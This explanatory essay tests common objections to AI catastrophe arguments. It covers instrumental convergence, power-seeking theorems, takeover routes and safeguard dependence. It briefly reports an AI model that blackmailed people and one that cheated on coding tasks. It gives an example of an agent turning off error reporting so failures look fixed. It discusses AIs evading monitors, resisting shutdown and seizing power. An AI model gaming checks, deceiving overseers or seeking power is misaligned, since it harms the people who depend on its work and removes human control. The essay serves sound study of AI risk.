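# Common objections to AI catastrophe, from "it has no body" to "smart agents cannot cooperate"

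## The objections, who raises them, and the terms needed

People who study AI catastrophe use the term for an event in which AI systems permanently take control of the world from humanity or kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for this danger at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about it since at least 2008, was blunter in *Time* in March 2023. He wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that every person on Earth dies. That same month, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. More than 33,000 people had signed it by July 2024, when Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, reviewed the debate and argued against the alarm in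 *Skeptic*'s "When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia".

The argument behind the warnings is short. Someone builds an AI far more capable than people. Its aims turn out to differ from what people want. It acts on them, and nobody manages to stop it. Five objections go straight at this story:

1. An AI would have no reason to harm us.
2. It has no body, so it could not harm us anyway.
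3. We could switch it off.
4. We could destroy it with weapons.
5. AIs would have to work together to beat us, and smart agents cannot cooperate.

### The terms

Some of the disagreement is about words. A *superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. A system would qualify if it outdid the best virologists, generals, programmers, and so on through the professions, at their own work. A chess engine doesn't qualify even though it beats every grandmaster, because it can only play chess.

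An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. For example, a program asked to repair a broken website is an agent if it searches the files, changes a line, detects that the site has crashed, and tries something else until the site works, but not if it only replies with advice.

A *misaligned* system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Suppose the repair agent has learned to make error reports go away, and finds that turning off error reporting is the quickest way to do it. The reports stop, but the site stays broken. The agent is not malicious, and it may be very good at what it does.

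*Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that people now make, whether or not anyone dies. AI systems that ran the courts, the banks and the army, and that no election could remove, would have taken over even if they kept everyone well fed. *Extinction* is a stronger claim. It means the death of all humans, so a plague that killed nine people in ten would not count. An objection can be a good argument against extinction without being a good argument against takeover. For instance, an AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep people alive but no reason to let them govern.

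### The objections and their speakers

The objection that an AI would have no reason to harm anyone comes in several versions, not all based on the same reasoning. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, took his version from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written two years earlier that tales of AI doom "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". On this view, people want to dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and a machine has no such ancestors. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reasoned in the same way in a post that Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes at length: "There is no reason to build these drives into our AI systems." The standard reply, known as the thesis of instrumental convergence, is that a drive for resources or survival would arise without being built in,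 as a means to almost any goal. LeCun knew this reply but rejected it, arguing that engineers would have to be brilliant to build so effective a machine and stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards.

Shermer's 2024 article in Skeptic adds an argument from the science writer Michael Chorost. Chorost holds that an AI without feelings cannot want anything, and that an AI that does want things will have to learn right from wrong because it will live among people who reward and punish it. The second claim depends on another objection, that people could switch off or otherwise restrain an AI. They can punish it only for as long as they can do that, and the two sides disagree about whether they could.

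In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written in 2023 during a year working on safety at OpenAI, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He grants that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, much as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals so completely, because education has, on the whole, improved what people want as well as their skill at getting it. He提offers instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a’play on "orthogonal", which means at a right angle. His thesis is a claim about odds, and he puts the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction at around 2 per cent. He also calls his answer an emotional one.

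The clearest text on the no-body objection is *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), by the economist Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. "All they do is talk," Smith wrote, and only when someone tells them to. He listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and asked how a chatbot could cause each one. He thought that nobody would let a chatbot's text decide whether to launch missiles, that robots do not take orders in prose, and that a recipe for a weapon must already be in some library, or the model could not have learned it. On the remaining possibility, persuasion, he answered that cults and despots already talk people into terrible things, so weapons that a persuasive chatbot could set off were never safe. He added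 that a rogue chatbot would have to start by destroying humanity, since any smaller attack would put everyone on guard.

Smith was writing about the chatbots of early 2023, and in the same post he allowed that a more general AI, if anyone ever built one, "might indeed kill us all". Aaronson's best-known doubt was also limited, to the next model or two. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, a post from the spring of 2023, he said that the story leading from a training run for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to the death of all life had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an online reply to Aaronson, Shermer and Smith from April 2023, attributes to all three the view that it is inconceivable that a hostile AI could end the human race. (Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site while its operators saw false readings;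 Skynet is the AI of the *Terminator* films.) The reply overstates what Aaronson and Smith wrote in these posts, and a fair answer to the objection should address their weaker, more careful claims.

Smith has since taken part of it back. In early 2026, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he had missed the simple fact that computer code is a language too, and that models had learned to write it "in an automated, end-to-end, agentic fashion". A surrounding program runs what the model writes as a command and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next command, until the job is done or the model stops. Tractors, harvesters and food factories run on software, and biology laboratories increasingly do, so a system that writes and runs code can affect a good deal of the physical world without limbs. AI models also now give people better advice than a library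 search. Smith cites a test of practical problem-solving in virology laboratories on which PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. The test measured troubleshooting knowledge rather than bench work, but o3 dates from 2025 and is well behind the systems of late 2026.

Smith still expects that AI will need people to do its physical work for years to come. He also still thinks a very advanced AI would judge peaceful coexistence a better option than genocide, which is the no-reason objection. Months earlier, Smith (2025) had said in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was "not very afraid" of superintelligent AI destroying humanity. His chief worry in 2026 is that a human terrorist will get an AI to design a hundred viruses and hack the laboratories that could make them, which would not require the AI to have a motive of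 its own.

The off-switch objection is at least as old as Alan Turing's remark about turning off the power. Alan Winfield, a British engineering professor whom Shermer quotes in Skeptic, makes a careful version of it. He lists five conditions for a catastrophe: people build an AI equal to a human; it comes to understand fully how it works; it improves itself into a superintelligence; it starts to consume resources, by accident or by malice; and "we fail to pull the plug". He concludes that this is possible but improbable. Shermer had already made the same complaint in Scientific American in 2017, objecting to scenarios built on "a long sequence of if-then" steps.

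The form of this argument is sound, since a series of steps is never more probable than its least likely step. How reassuring it is depends on the probability of each step. If five independent steps each have a 50 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3 per cent; if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 59 per cent. Winfield's steps are also not independent, because the more capable the AI has become by the fourth step, the more likely people are to fail at the fifth. Shermer argues that AI will advance gradually enough for people to see trouble coming, and that "we would have the time to reprogram it before it got out of control". Aaronson also mentions unplugging in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but he isn't raising this objection. He imagines using muscles that a cleverer being lacks to pull its plug, and says he does not want to be that kind of bully.

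The weapons objection is harder to attribute to anyone, and Aaronson, Shermer and Smith do not make it in the pieces described above. It holds that armies could destroy an AI with missiles, because its chips sit in very large buildings that cannot move and need a great deal of electricity. The nearest thing to it in print comes from the other camp. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* called for a worldwide halt to ever-larger AI systems, which Aaronson summarises as a shutdown backed, if necessary, by military strikes on the computing centres. Both sides assume such strikes would work, but Yudkowsky wants the threat of force in place before a superintelligence exists, while the objection relies on using force afterwards. In the comments under *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, at least one reader takes the danger to the AI seriously, noting that it would have to keep armies away from its industry and computing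 centres.

The last objection concerns cooperation. Its mild form is that there will be many AIs with different owners, and that they will keep one another in check. Smith relies on it in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He observes that no company has held a monopoly even briefly, so if the AI that writes the code for tractors goes rogue, "humans can call in another AI to fix it". He concedes that the AIs might all collude, but this is well down his list of fears. A commenter under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is more scornful. The commenter sums up the hopeful case as "My good AI will stop your bad AI", and calls the idea that AIs might strike bargains by showing each other their source code "galaxy-brained". The post itself takes the opposite view, that strongly superhuman AIs would probably be better at making credible promises to each other than to humans.

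The strong form of the objection holds that intelligence itself prevents cooperation. Whenever each party to a deal gains by cheating, a clever party will realize this, realize that the others do too, and cheat first. This is hard to reconcile with one of Shermer's reasons for calm in Skeptic, which is that an AI with moral emotions might well develop reciprocity and cooperativeness towards humans, in part because it would have to bargain with them. Someone who holds both views needs to explain why superintelligent machines would learn to keep their word to people but never to each other.

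### The catalogues of sceptical arguments

Two surveys have tried to collect such arguments. The earlier, a 2021 paper by the University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, sorts more than thirty objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Three of the five objections are in the technical group, as "We can Always just Turn it Off", "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" and "Self-preservation and Control Drives Don't Just Appear They Have to be Programmed In". The other two, on the use of weapons and the difficulty of cooperation, have no entry, even in the long appendix of objections that Yampolskiy leaves for future work.

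His replies are a few sentences each. He answers the off-switch objection by saying that computer viruses are a weak form of malevolent AI and that nobody can simply turn them off. He answers the no-body objection by listing what an AI could use through the internet, including hired help, digital money, connected devices and made-to-order DNA. These replies outline arguments more than they develop them, and the paper is openly partisan. It compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change and spends pages on the sceptics' conflicts of interest and cognitive biases before addressing their objections.

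*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title, at least separates denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from sceptics, who accept that there is some danger but doubt its extent. By that test Aaronson is plainly a sceptic, and so was Smith in 2023. But the survey groups the arguments by the type of mistaken thinking behind them, under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", and so assumes from the start that each one is a mistake. Shermer's point about long chains of conditions appears under the second heading. The reply there is that AI already does harm and will do more as it grows more sophisticated, which may well be true but does not address the arithmetic of a long chain of conditions.

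Yampolskiy calls the off-switch objection "very common" and the no-body objection "common", and *Stuxnet, not Skynet* reports that people new to the debate focus on computers' lack of arms and legs. Neither source gives a count. These are the impressions of people who have had to answer the same points many times.

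## Stating an objection so that it can be tested

"ChatGPT has no hands" is true, but people disagree about what follows from it. That depends on which AI the speaker means and what the speaker thinks it cannot do. To make such a remark testable, one has to specify which step in the argument for catastrophe the speaker denies, how capable the AI is, which outcome the speaker rules out, and what observation would count against the claim.

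### The four links

The case for catastrophe has these links:

1. Motive: an AI has aims that give it a reason to act against people.
2. Means: it can do enough in the world to carry those aims out.
3. Failure of human defences: people do not notice in time, or they notice and cannot stop it.
4. Coordination among AIs: where one AI could not manage alone, several work together, and no AI on the human side prevents them.

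The no-reason objection is that an AI would have no motive to cause a catastrophe, and the no-body objection is that it would lack the means. The off-switch and weapons objections both rest on the claim that human defences would hold. The cooperation objection is that AIs could not coordinate, so it doesn't apply to an AI strong enough to act alone.

Some popular arguments deny none of these. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three arguments from the press as premises and conclusions. One is that talk of existential risk, by which they mean the risk of human extinction, distracts from the harm AI does now. They found little evidence of that. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Even good evidence of distraction would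 not make the danger any smaller, just as a warning about an asteroid could crowd out all other news and still be correct.

Another of the three arguments is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, greed or malice, so working on those failings makes it unnecessary to study AI takeover. A defender can answer any counterexample by tracing the disaster back to somebody's mistake. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, the claim is then trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do. Only the remaining argument denies a link, the failure of human defences, by claiming that humanity would pass several checkpoints at which it could still intervene.

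### Working through "ChatGPT has no hands"

Someone who objects that an AI has no hands is claiming that it lacks the means to cause a catastrophe. That claim has no bearing on what an AI would want or on whether anyone could stop it. If the same person, when pressed, says that ChatGPT would never want to hurt anyone, that is a different objection and needs its own test.

The objection also needs to specify how capable the AI is. "ChatGPT" might mean a program whose replies do nothing until a person reads them, the same model connected to software that runs its commands, or any AI, including a superintelligence. The remark is close to right about the bare chatbot, which was Smith's subject in 2023, but it needs an argument if it is about a superintelligence, since nobody can inspect one.

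A well-known exchange shows why an objection should specify how capable a system it is about. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the argument for existential risk ("x-risk"). By superhuman AI she meant systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and many of her doubts are reasonable for such systems. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. One machine slightly cleverer than von Neumann should therefore not be expected to produce a new superweapon by itself. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that her gaps are either addressed elsewhere or disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. In their version, people keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity,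 so the abilities of the first superhuman system hardly matter. Grace and her critics may both be right, because they are discussing different systems. The remaining dispute is whether people could use the time between the first superhuman system and those later ones to improve their defences.

To be testable, an objection must also specify which outcome it denies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates human extinction from irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which is close to takeover. The paper stresses that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction. People live across the world in very different conditions, and some would adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The "no hands" objection is weak as a denial of serious harm, because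 an AI could still act through computer systems and through people it pays or persuades. It is much stronger against extinction, at least while an AI depends on human workers to keep the power on.

A version of the "it has no body" objection worth testing might be that a superintelligence with internet access but no robots of its own could not get enough physical work done to take lasting control from humanity.

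Evidence against this objection has to be available before a catastrophe, so it has to come from weaker systems. Testers could give an AI agent a budget and a harmless physical job, such as getting a device built from parts that separate suppliers make, with no supplier knowing what it is for. Success would count against the objection, and more so if each generation of agents managed longer and harder jobs. Failure is harder to interpret because its cause matters. If the agent loses track of its own plan, that is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since the next model may not have that problem. If it fails because every supplier insists on meeting the customer in person, greater intelligence might not help, and the objection gains some support.

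### Grace's gaps and what would reveal them

Grace's list is a good model for this last step. Under nearly every counterargument, she describes what the world might look like if that gap in the case for AI risk matters.

Several of her gaps concern motive. A system can pursue a goal in familiar circumstances without searching for every possible means to it. She calls systems that mostly behave this way "weak pseudo-agents". If these are the systems people buy, the world will contain AIs that forecast sales and plan strategy for Walmart but never consider seizing a country on its behalf. She also asks how much easier takeover would have to be before it made sense. One of her own goals is finding romance, and ruling the universe might help a little with that, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. Takeover would presumably take an AI less effort, but how much less is an empirical question.

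She also doubts that small errors in an AI's values must be disastrous. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Perhaps they would learn human values equally well. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a face generator only has to produce more of what it has seen. Nobody has examples of superhuman performance for an AI to copy, and when a program searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result is not a face. This suggests studying how systems behave when they optimize hard for a learned goal, because imitation is the easier case.

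Grace's main point about means is that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. An AI's power would then depend partly on whether people let it own property, earn money or hold office. If this gap between intelligence and power matters, AIs will do brilliant work and their owners will keep the proceeds. Grace concedes that AIs probably absorb written knowledge and coordinate better than people do, which makes the argument somewhat less reassuring.

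Her description of the demand for AI is already out of date. She described most demand as being for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. By late 2025, businesses were already trying to build more autonomous, goal-directed agents because these might be useful and profitable, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review for the website Lawfare. That counts against the hope that the market would not want agents, but not against the point about weak pseudo-agents, since a commercial agent need not look for every means to its goal.

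Grace's broadest objection is that the argument for AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can, but people mostly keep them under control. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a corporation consists of a fairly small number of people who only partly share its aims and who coordinate badly. If that is the relevant difference, the comparison depends on whether AIs would coordinate better than employees do. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern" but sees no basis for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

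### One route and many

An objection can be entirely right about one way of taking over and still make little difference. Invented numbers show why. Suppose a misaligned AI has five routes to takeover, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and that success or failure on one has no effect on the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

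1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent.

Proving one of the routes impossible lowers the total only to 34 per cent. Winfield's point about long chains still applies within each route, but extra routes raise the total.

Now suppose that all five routes need the AI to stay undetected, and that it has a 25 per cent chance of doing so. If it does, each route has a 40 per cent chance, again independently. Each route taken alone still has a 10 per cent chance, because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. But the total is now

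0.25 × (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 23 per cent.

The total is lower because detection defeats all five routes at once.

| | Five separate routes | Five routes that all need secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| All routes open | 41% | 23% |
| One route closed | 34% | 22% |
| Three routes closed | 19% | 16% |
| All routes open, chance of staying hidden halved | no effect | 12% |

If five routes to takeover all need secrecy, halving the AI's chance of staying hidden reduces the risk more than closing three of them. So a good objection identifies a bottleneck that every route has to pass through. The strongest form of "ChatGPT has no hands" is that every route to takeover needs physical work and that people control enough of that work to refuse it. Anyone who makes this claim has to check all the routes, including any that would open later. For example, an AI might need secrecy only until it was strong enough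 to fight openly, and secrecy would then no longer be a bottleneck.

Kraus suggests countering an AI's secrecy by having cheap, fast language models continuously read its memory, outputs and emails for signs of malice. This would help against many routes to catastrophe at once, provided the AI could not deceive or recruit the monitors.

Dependence between safeguards works against the defenders. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time, where any one is enough to prevent disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together, in which case nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai review seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively conclude that many share the same weaknesses.

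The remedy is to judge each safeguard on the assumption that the earlier ones have already failed. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this in their work on "survival stories", the ways humanity might survive. *What are the odds?* (2025) lists the safeguards in their scheme as a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment (AIs with acceptable aims) and oversight. The estimate for oversight, for instance, has to be the chance that it works in a world where alignment has failed.

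Cappelen and his co-authors accept a critic's point that their list of ways humanity might survive gives only an upper bound on the risk, because it may leave some out. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons to stay away, and they doubt that a sensible list misses much. If we instead list an AI's routes to takeover and estimate each one correctly, the total is a lower bound, because the AI might find another route.

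### Faults in the replies

A common reply to an objection is that the AI "would think of something". This is a fair reminder that any list of an AI's options is incomplete, but it is useless as an answer to every obstacle, because no failure by any AI could count as evidence against it.

Even careful writers answer objections by appealing to the definition of superintelligence. When Swoboda and colleagues assess the checkpoints argument, they note that a superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, including planning and persuasion. They infer that it would probably find resources without human help, hack its way to weapons and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. Some of this may be right, but the definition only implies that the AI is better than people at these things, which may not be enough. How hard it is to break into a laboratory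 also depends on its security. A testable reply would name a type of obstacle and predict that AI agents will get past it by methods their testers had not foreseen, and more often with each generation.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the fullest complaint about untestable arguments. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at the AI company Mechanize, and say critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. Their paper responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It asks for a theory that makes predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence, rather than proof from a superintelligence that already exists, and says the book has none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its aims, since its makers trained it to sound friendly. The paper replies that, by the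 same reasoning, a colleague's homemade cookies might be a plot to poison the office.

The cookie example is weaker than it looks, because people trust a colleague's baking from long experience that colleagues rarely poison anyone. Training a chatbot for friendliness would produce friendly talk whether or not the system had other aims, so the talk is little evidence either way. Barnett and his co-authors are still right that the pessimists should name some other observation that would settle the question. Being unfalsifiable does not make a theory false, but it is a good reason not to be nearly certain of it.

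Their own alternative has a similar problem. The book's online appendix lists misbehaviour by real systems, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model. Barnett and colleagues classify every item as human behaviour and therefore as evidence against alien drives. But these models learned from human writing, so almost anything they do wrong will have a human precedent, and it is hard to say what would count as alien. A blackmailing AI is a problem whether its behaviour is called human or alien, though Barnett and colleagues stress that such behaviour is rare.

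The argument over "one try" is easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot easily take over the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and fix faults. Kraus also finds no clear reason in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to expect a sharp break. Researchers can at least check whether a safety method that worked on one generation of AIs still works on the next. Repeated sudden failures would favour the pessimists, while repeated successes would favour their critics, though they could not fully settle whether the methods would work on the first AI strong enough to kill everyone.

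Another fault is to argue for serious harm and then claim to have shown extinction. Swoboda and colleagues find that both sides use terms loosely. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of the danger, appears to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, while the critic Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons and structural violence without separating them. Swoboda and colleagues' own answer on checkpoints has a similar gap. They define existential risk as extinction, but then describe a machine that manipulates markets and that nobody can turn off without widespread disruption. This example supports a fear of losing control but doesn't explain how everyone would die.

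Finally, people mistake the plausibility of one story for the probability of catastrophe. Three chapters of the book follow a fictional AI named Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and conquers the Earth. Kraus objects that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Its plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. A story like this can show where better security would have stopped the AI, but each added detail makes the story less likely as well as more vivid. Sceptics make a similar mistake when they find flaws in one story and think they have ruled out every route to catastrophe.

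Adding a number does not by itself make a claim testable. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity, with the work of John Graunt. In 1662 Graunt used London's parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure, but nobody can do the same for the 99.5 per cent chance of death by AI that, according to Kraus, Yudkowsky gave a *New York Times* columnist, or for Aaronson's 2 per cent.

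## Testing the claim that an AI would have no reason to harm people

Pinker and LeCun are right that a program can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. Some people add that software would have nothing to fight us for, because it would not need farmland, drinking water or houses and could pursue its interests inside a computer. On this view, an AI would turn on people only if somebody gave it a hostile motive, and few engineers would want to do that.

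Many people who fear AI accept the point about domination. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. The worry is that an AI could come into conflict with people over things it wants only as a means to something else.

### Means that suit almost any end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. It starts with an agent that has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The goal could be fetching coffee or, in Bostrom's example, making as many paperclips as possible.

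Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to achieve it if it is still running, so it has a reason to stay in operation. It also has a reason to keep its current goal. A paperclip maximizer can foresee that if someone rewrites it to want as few paperclips as possible, there will be fewer paperclips. Money, materials, information and better reasoning would also help an agent achieve its goal. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental goals. They are instrumental because the agent wants them as means, and convergent because agents with very different final goals would all want them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to drivers who are going to different places but almost all have to stop for fuel.

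Nothing in the argument so far involves harming people, but people own most of the resources and can interfere with the agent's plans. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists two more premises the argument needs. The first is that developers cannot be confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained the tendency to seek power out of it. The second is that a superhuman agent with this tendency would be dangerous. It might succeed and leave people powerless, use its power for a goal that leaves no room for them, or kill or enslave them so that they could not threaten it later.

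The argument also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Aaronson disputes. Under this thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so an AI's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it cares about human welfare or dislikes power.

### What a digital mind would need

The same reasoning applies against the suggestion that a digital mind would ignore the physical world. Computation happens in chips, which need electricity, cooling, buildings and land. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent with a purely mathematical goal, proving the Riemann hypothesis. He thought it might rationally turn the planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

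*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, gives human examples of doing something only as a means to something else. Evolution gave people no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous mines there because they want things made of metal. People don't eat silage (fermented grass), but they make a great deal of it to feed to cattle.

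So a digital mind would have uses for matter and energy, but how much it wanted would depend on its goal. An AI whose only aim was to play one good game of chess against itself might need only the computer it had. Conflict with people becomes likely when more resources would always help the AI achieve its goal better. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, so they need not quarrel, but they probably will if there is not enough energy for both projects.

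### A theorem about keeping options open

The claim that power helps with "almost any" goal is vague, and several researchers have tried to prove a precise version. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, permanent shutdown. The second leads to three outcomes, and the agent can pick any of them and stay there. Since we know nothing about the agent's goals, we draw the value it places on each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the second door with probability 3/4. With *n* outcomes behind that door, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), so 99 outcomes would give 99 per cent.

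The agent in this example has no fear of death. It avoids shutdown because its favourite outcome is usually somewhere else.

The theorem does not require random draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and the highest value falls on shutdown in only 6 of them. So whatever goal we start with, most rearrangements of it favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a set of states and collects a reward in each. If the agent cares about its average reward over the long run, and has at least two other places where it could stay for good, most rearrangements of its rewards make it best to avoid ending up in shutdown.

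They also give a definition of power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over possible goals, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in which the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

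Turner and colleagues apply their result to Pac-Man. They keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the usual score with other reward functions. In one position, going left kills the player at once, while going right leaves thousands of possible long-run futures. Going right is therefore best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the real score.

From this they conjecture that highly capable agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They have not proved this part, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking in their sense disempowers anyone else. Seeking power in this sense need not be harmful. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent that wanted to save the whales would also have a reason to put itself in a good position to do so.

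### Training is not a lottery

The theorem holds for most rearrangements of a goal. It is informative about real AIs only if training is about as likely to produce one arrangement as another, but developers do not choose goals at random.

Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him approve of robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, the great majority of rearrangements favour some crime. But a longer list does not make Thorstad any more likely to have grown up to be a criminal. He thinks the same is true of an AI with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonably good training, though neither has to be perfect.

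Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. In the two-door example, for instance, if nine ways of counting sheep replaced shutdown, the best of the twelve outcomes would be in Dreamland three times out of four.

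If real agents would behave like this, the danger would be easy to prevent. It seems more likely that they would regard all nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, but then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do. A defender of the theorem can answer that a running AI has many possible futures that really do differ, while an AI that is switched off has only one. That difference would probably matter to most agents, but this is an assumption about what they value, and it cannot be established by counting outcomes alone.

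Alexander Turner, who led the work, has come to share some of these doubts. He has called it unrealistic to assume that if we might give an AI a certain goal, we might equally give it any rearrangement of that goal. He also says that his paper wrongly treated reward as the thing a trained agent tries to get. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to it. A dog that gets a biscuit each time it sits may come to want biscuits, or it may just get into the habit of sitting. Turner now considers perfectly optimal behaviour a misleading model for thinking about alignment. In 2022 he and a colleague published a sequel that extends the results to many kinds of imperfect decision-maker. He still thinks the sequel is informative about the default incentives of systems that choose actions for their outcomes. By September 2024,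 though, he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment than he had been.

### Which means are convergent

Philosophers have approached the question without assuming that agents collect rewards. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent named Sia whose desires we select at random. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either one, so she is no more likely to prefer seizing resources than leaving them alone.

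Biases do appear in more complicated decisions, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia has three options, one with a certain result and two lotteries over many outcomes. A big lottery mixes good outcomes with bad ones, so its value to her will be close to average, whereas the certain result could be much better or much worse. The certain option is therefore the best about half the time, and each lottery about a quarter of the time. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, acquiring resources or improving her own mind, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

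One reply is that money and survival are valuable mostly for what they let an agent do later, so a bias towards having more choices may still lead an AI to seek them. Gallow's answer, as Thorstad reports it, is that getting rid of people might close off options, because it would leave the AI with fewer others to interact with. The bias against chance is similarly hard to apply, because subduing people would remove a source of unpredictability but attempting it would be a considerable gamble.

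Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the original claim. In his model, an agent can rank final outcomes in any order, and it moves through a decision tree that branches at each choice and each chance event. He shows that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several reasonable definitions of power, if we know nothing about the agent's goals. But these definitions often don't settle which option gives the agent more power. If an agent can have either a chip factory or a television network, which one makes it more powerful depends on whether it needs to compute something or persuade someone, so an observer who doesn't know its goals cannot predict its choice.

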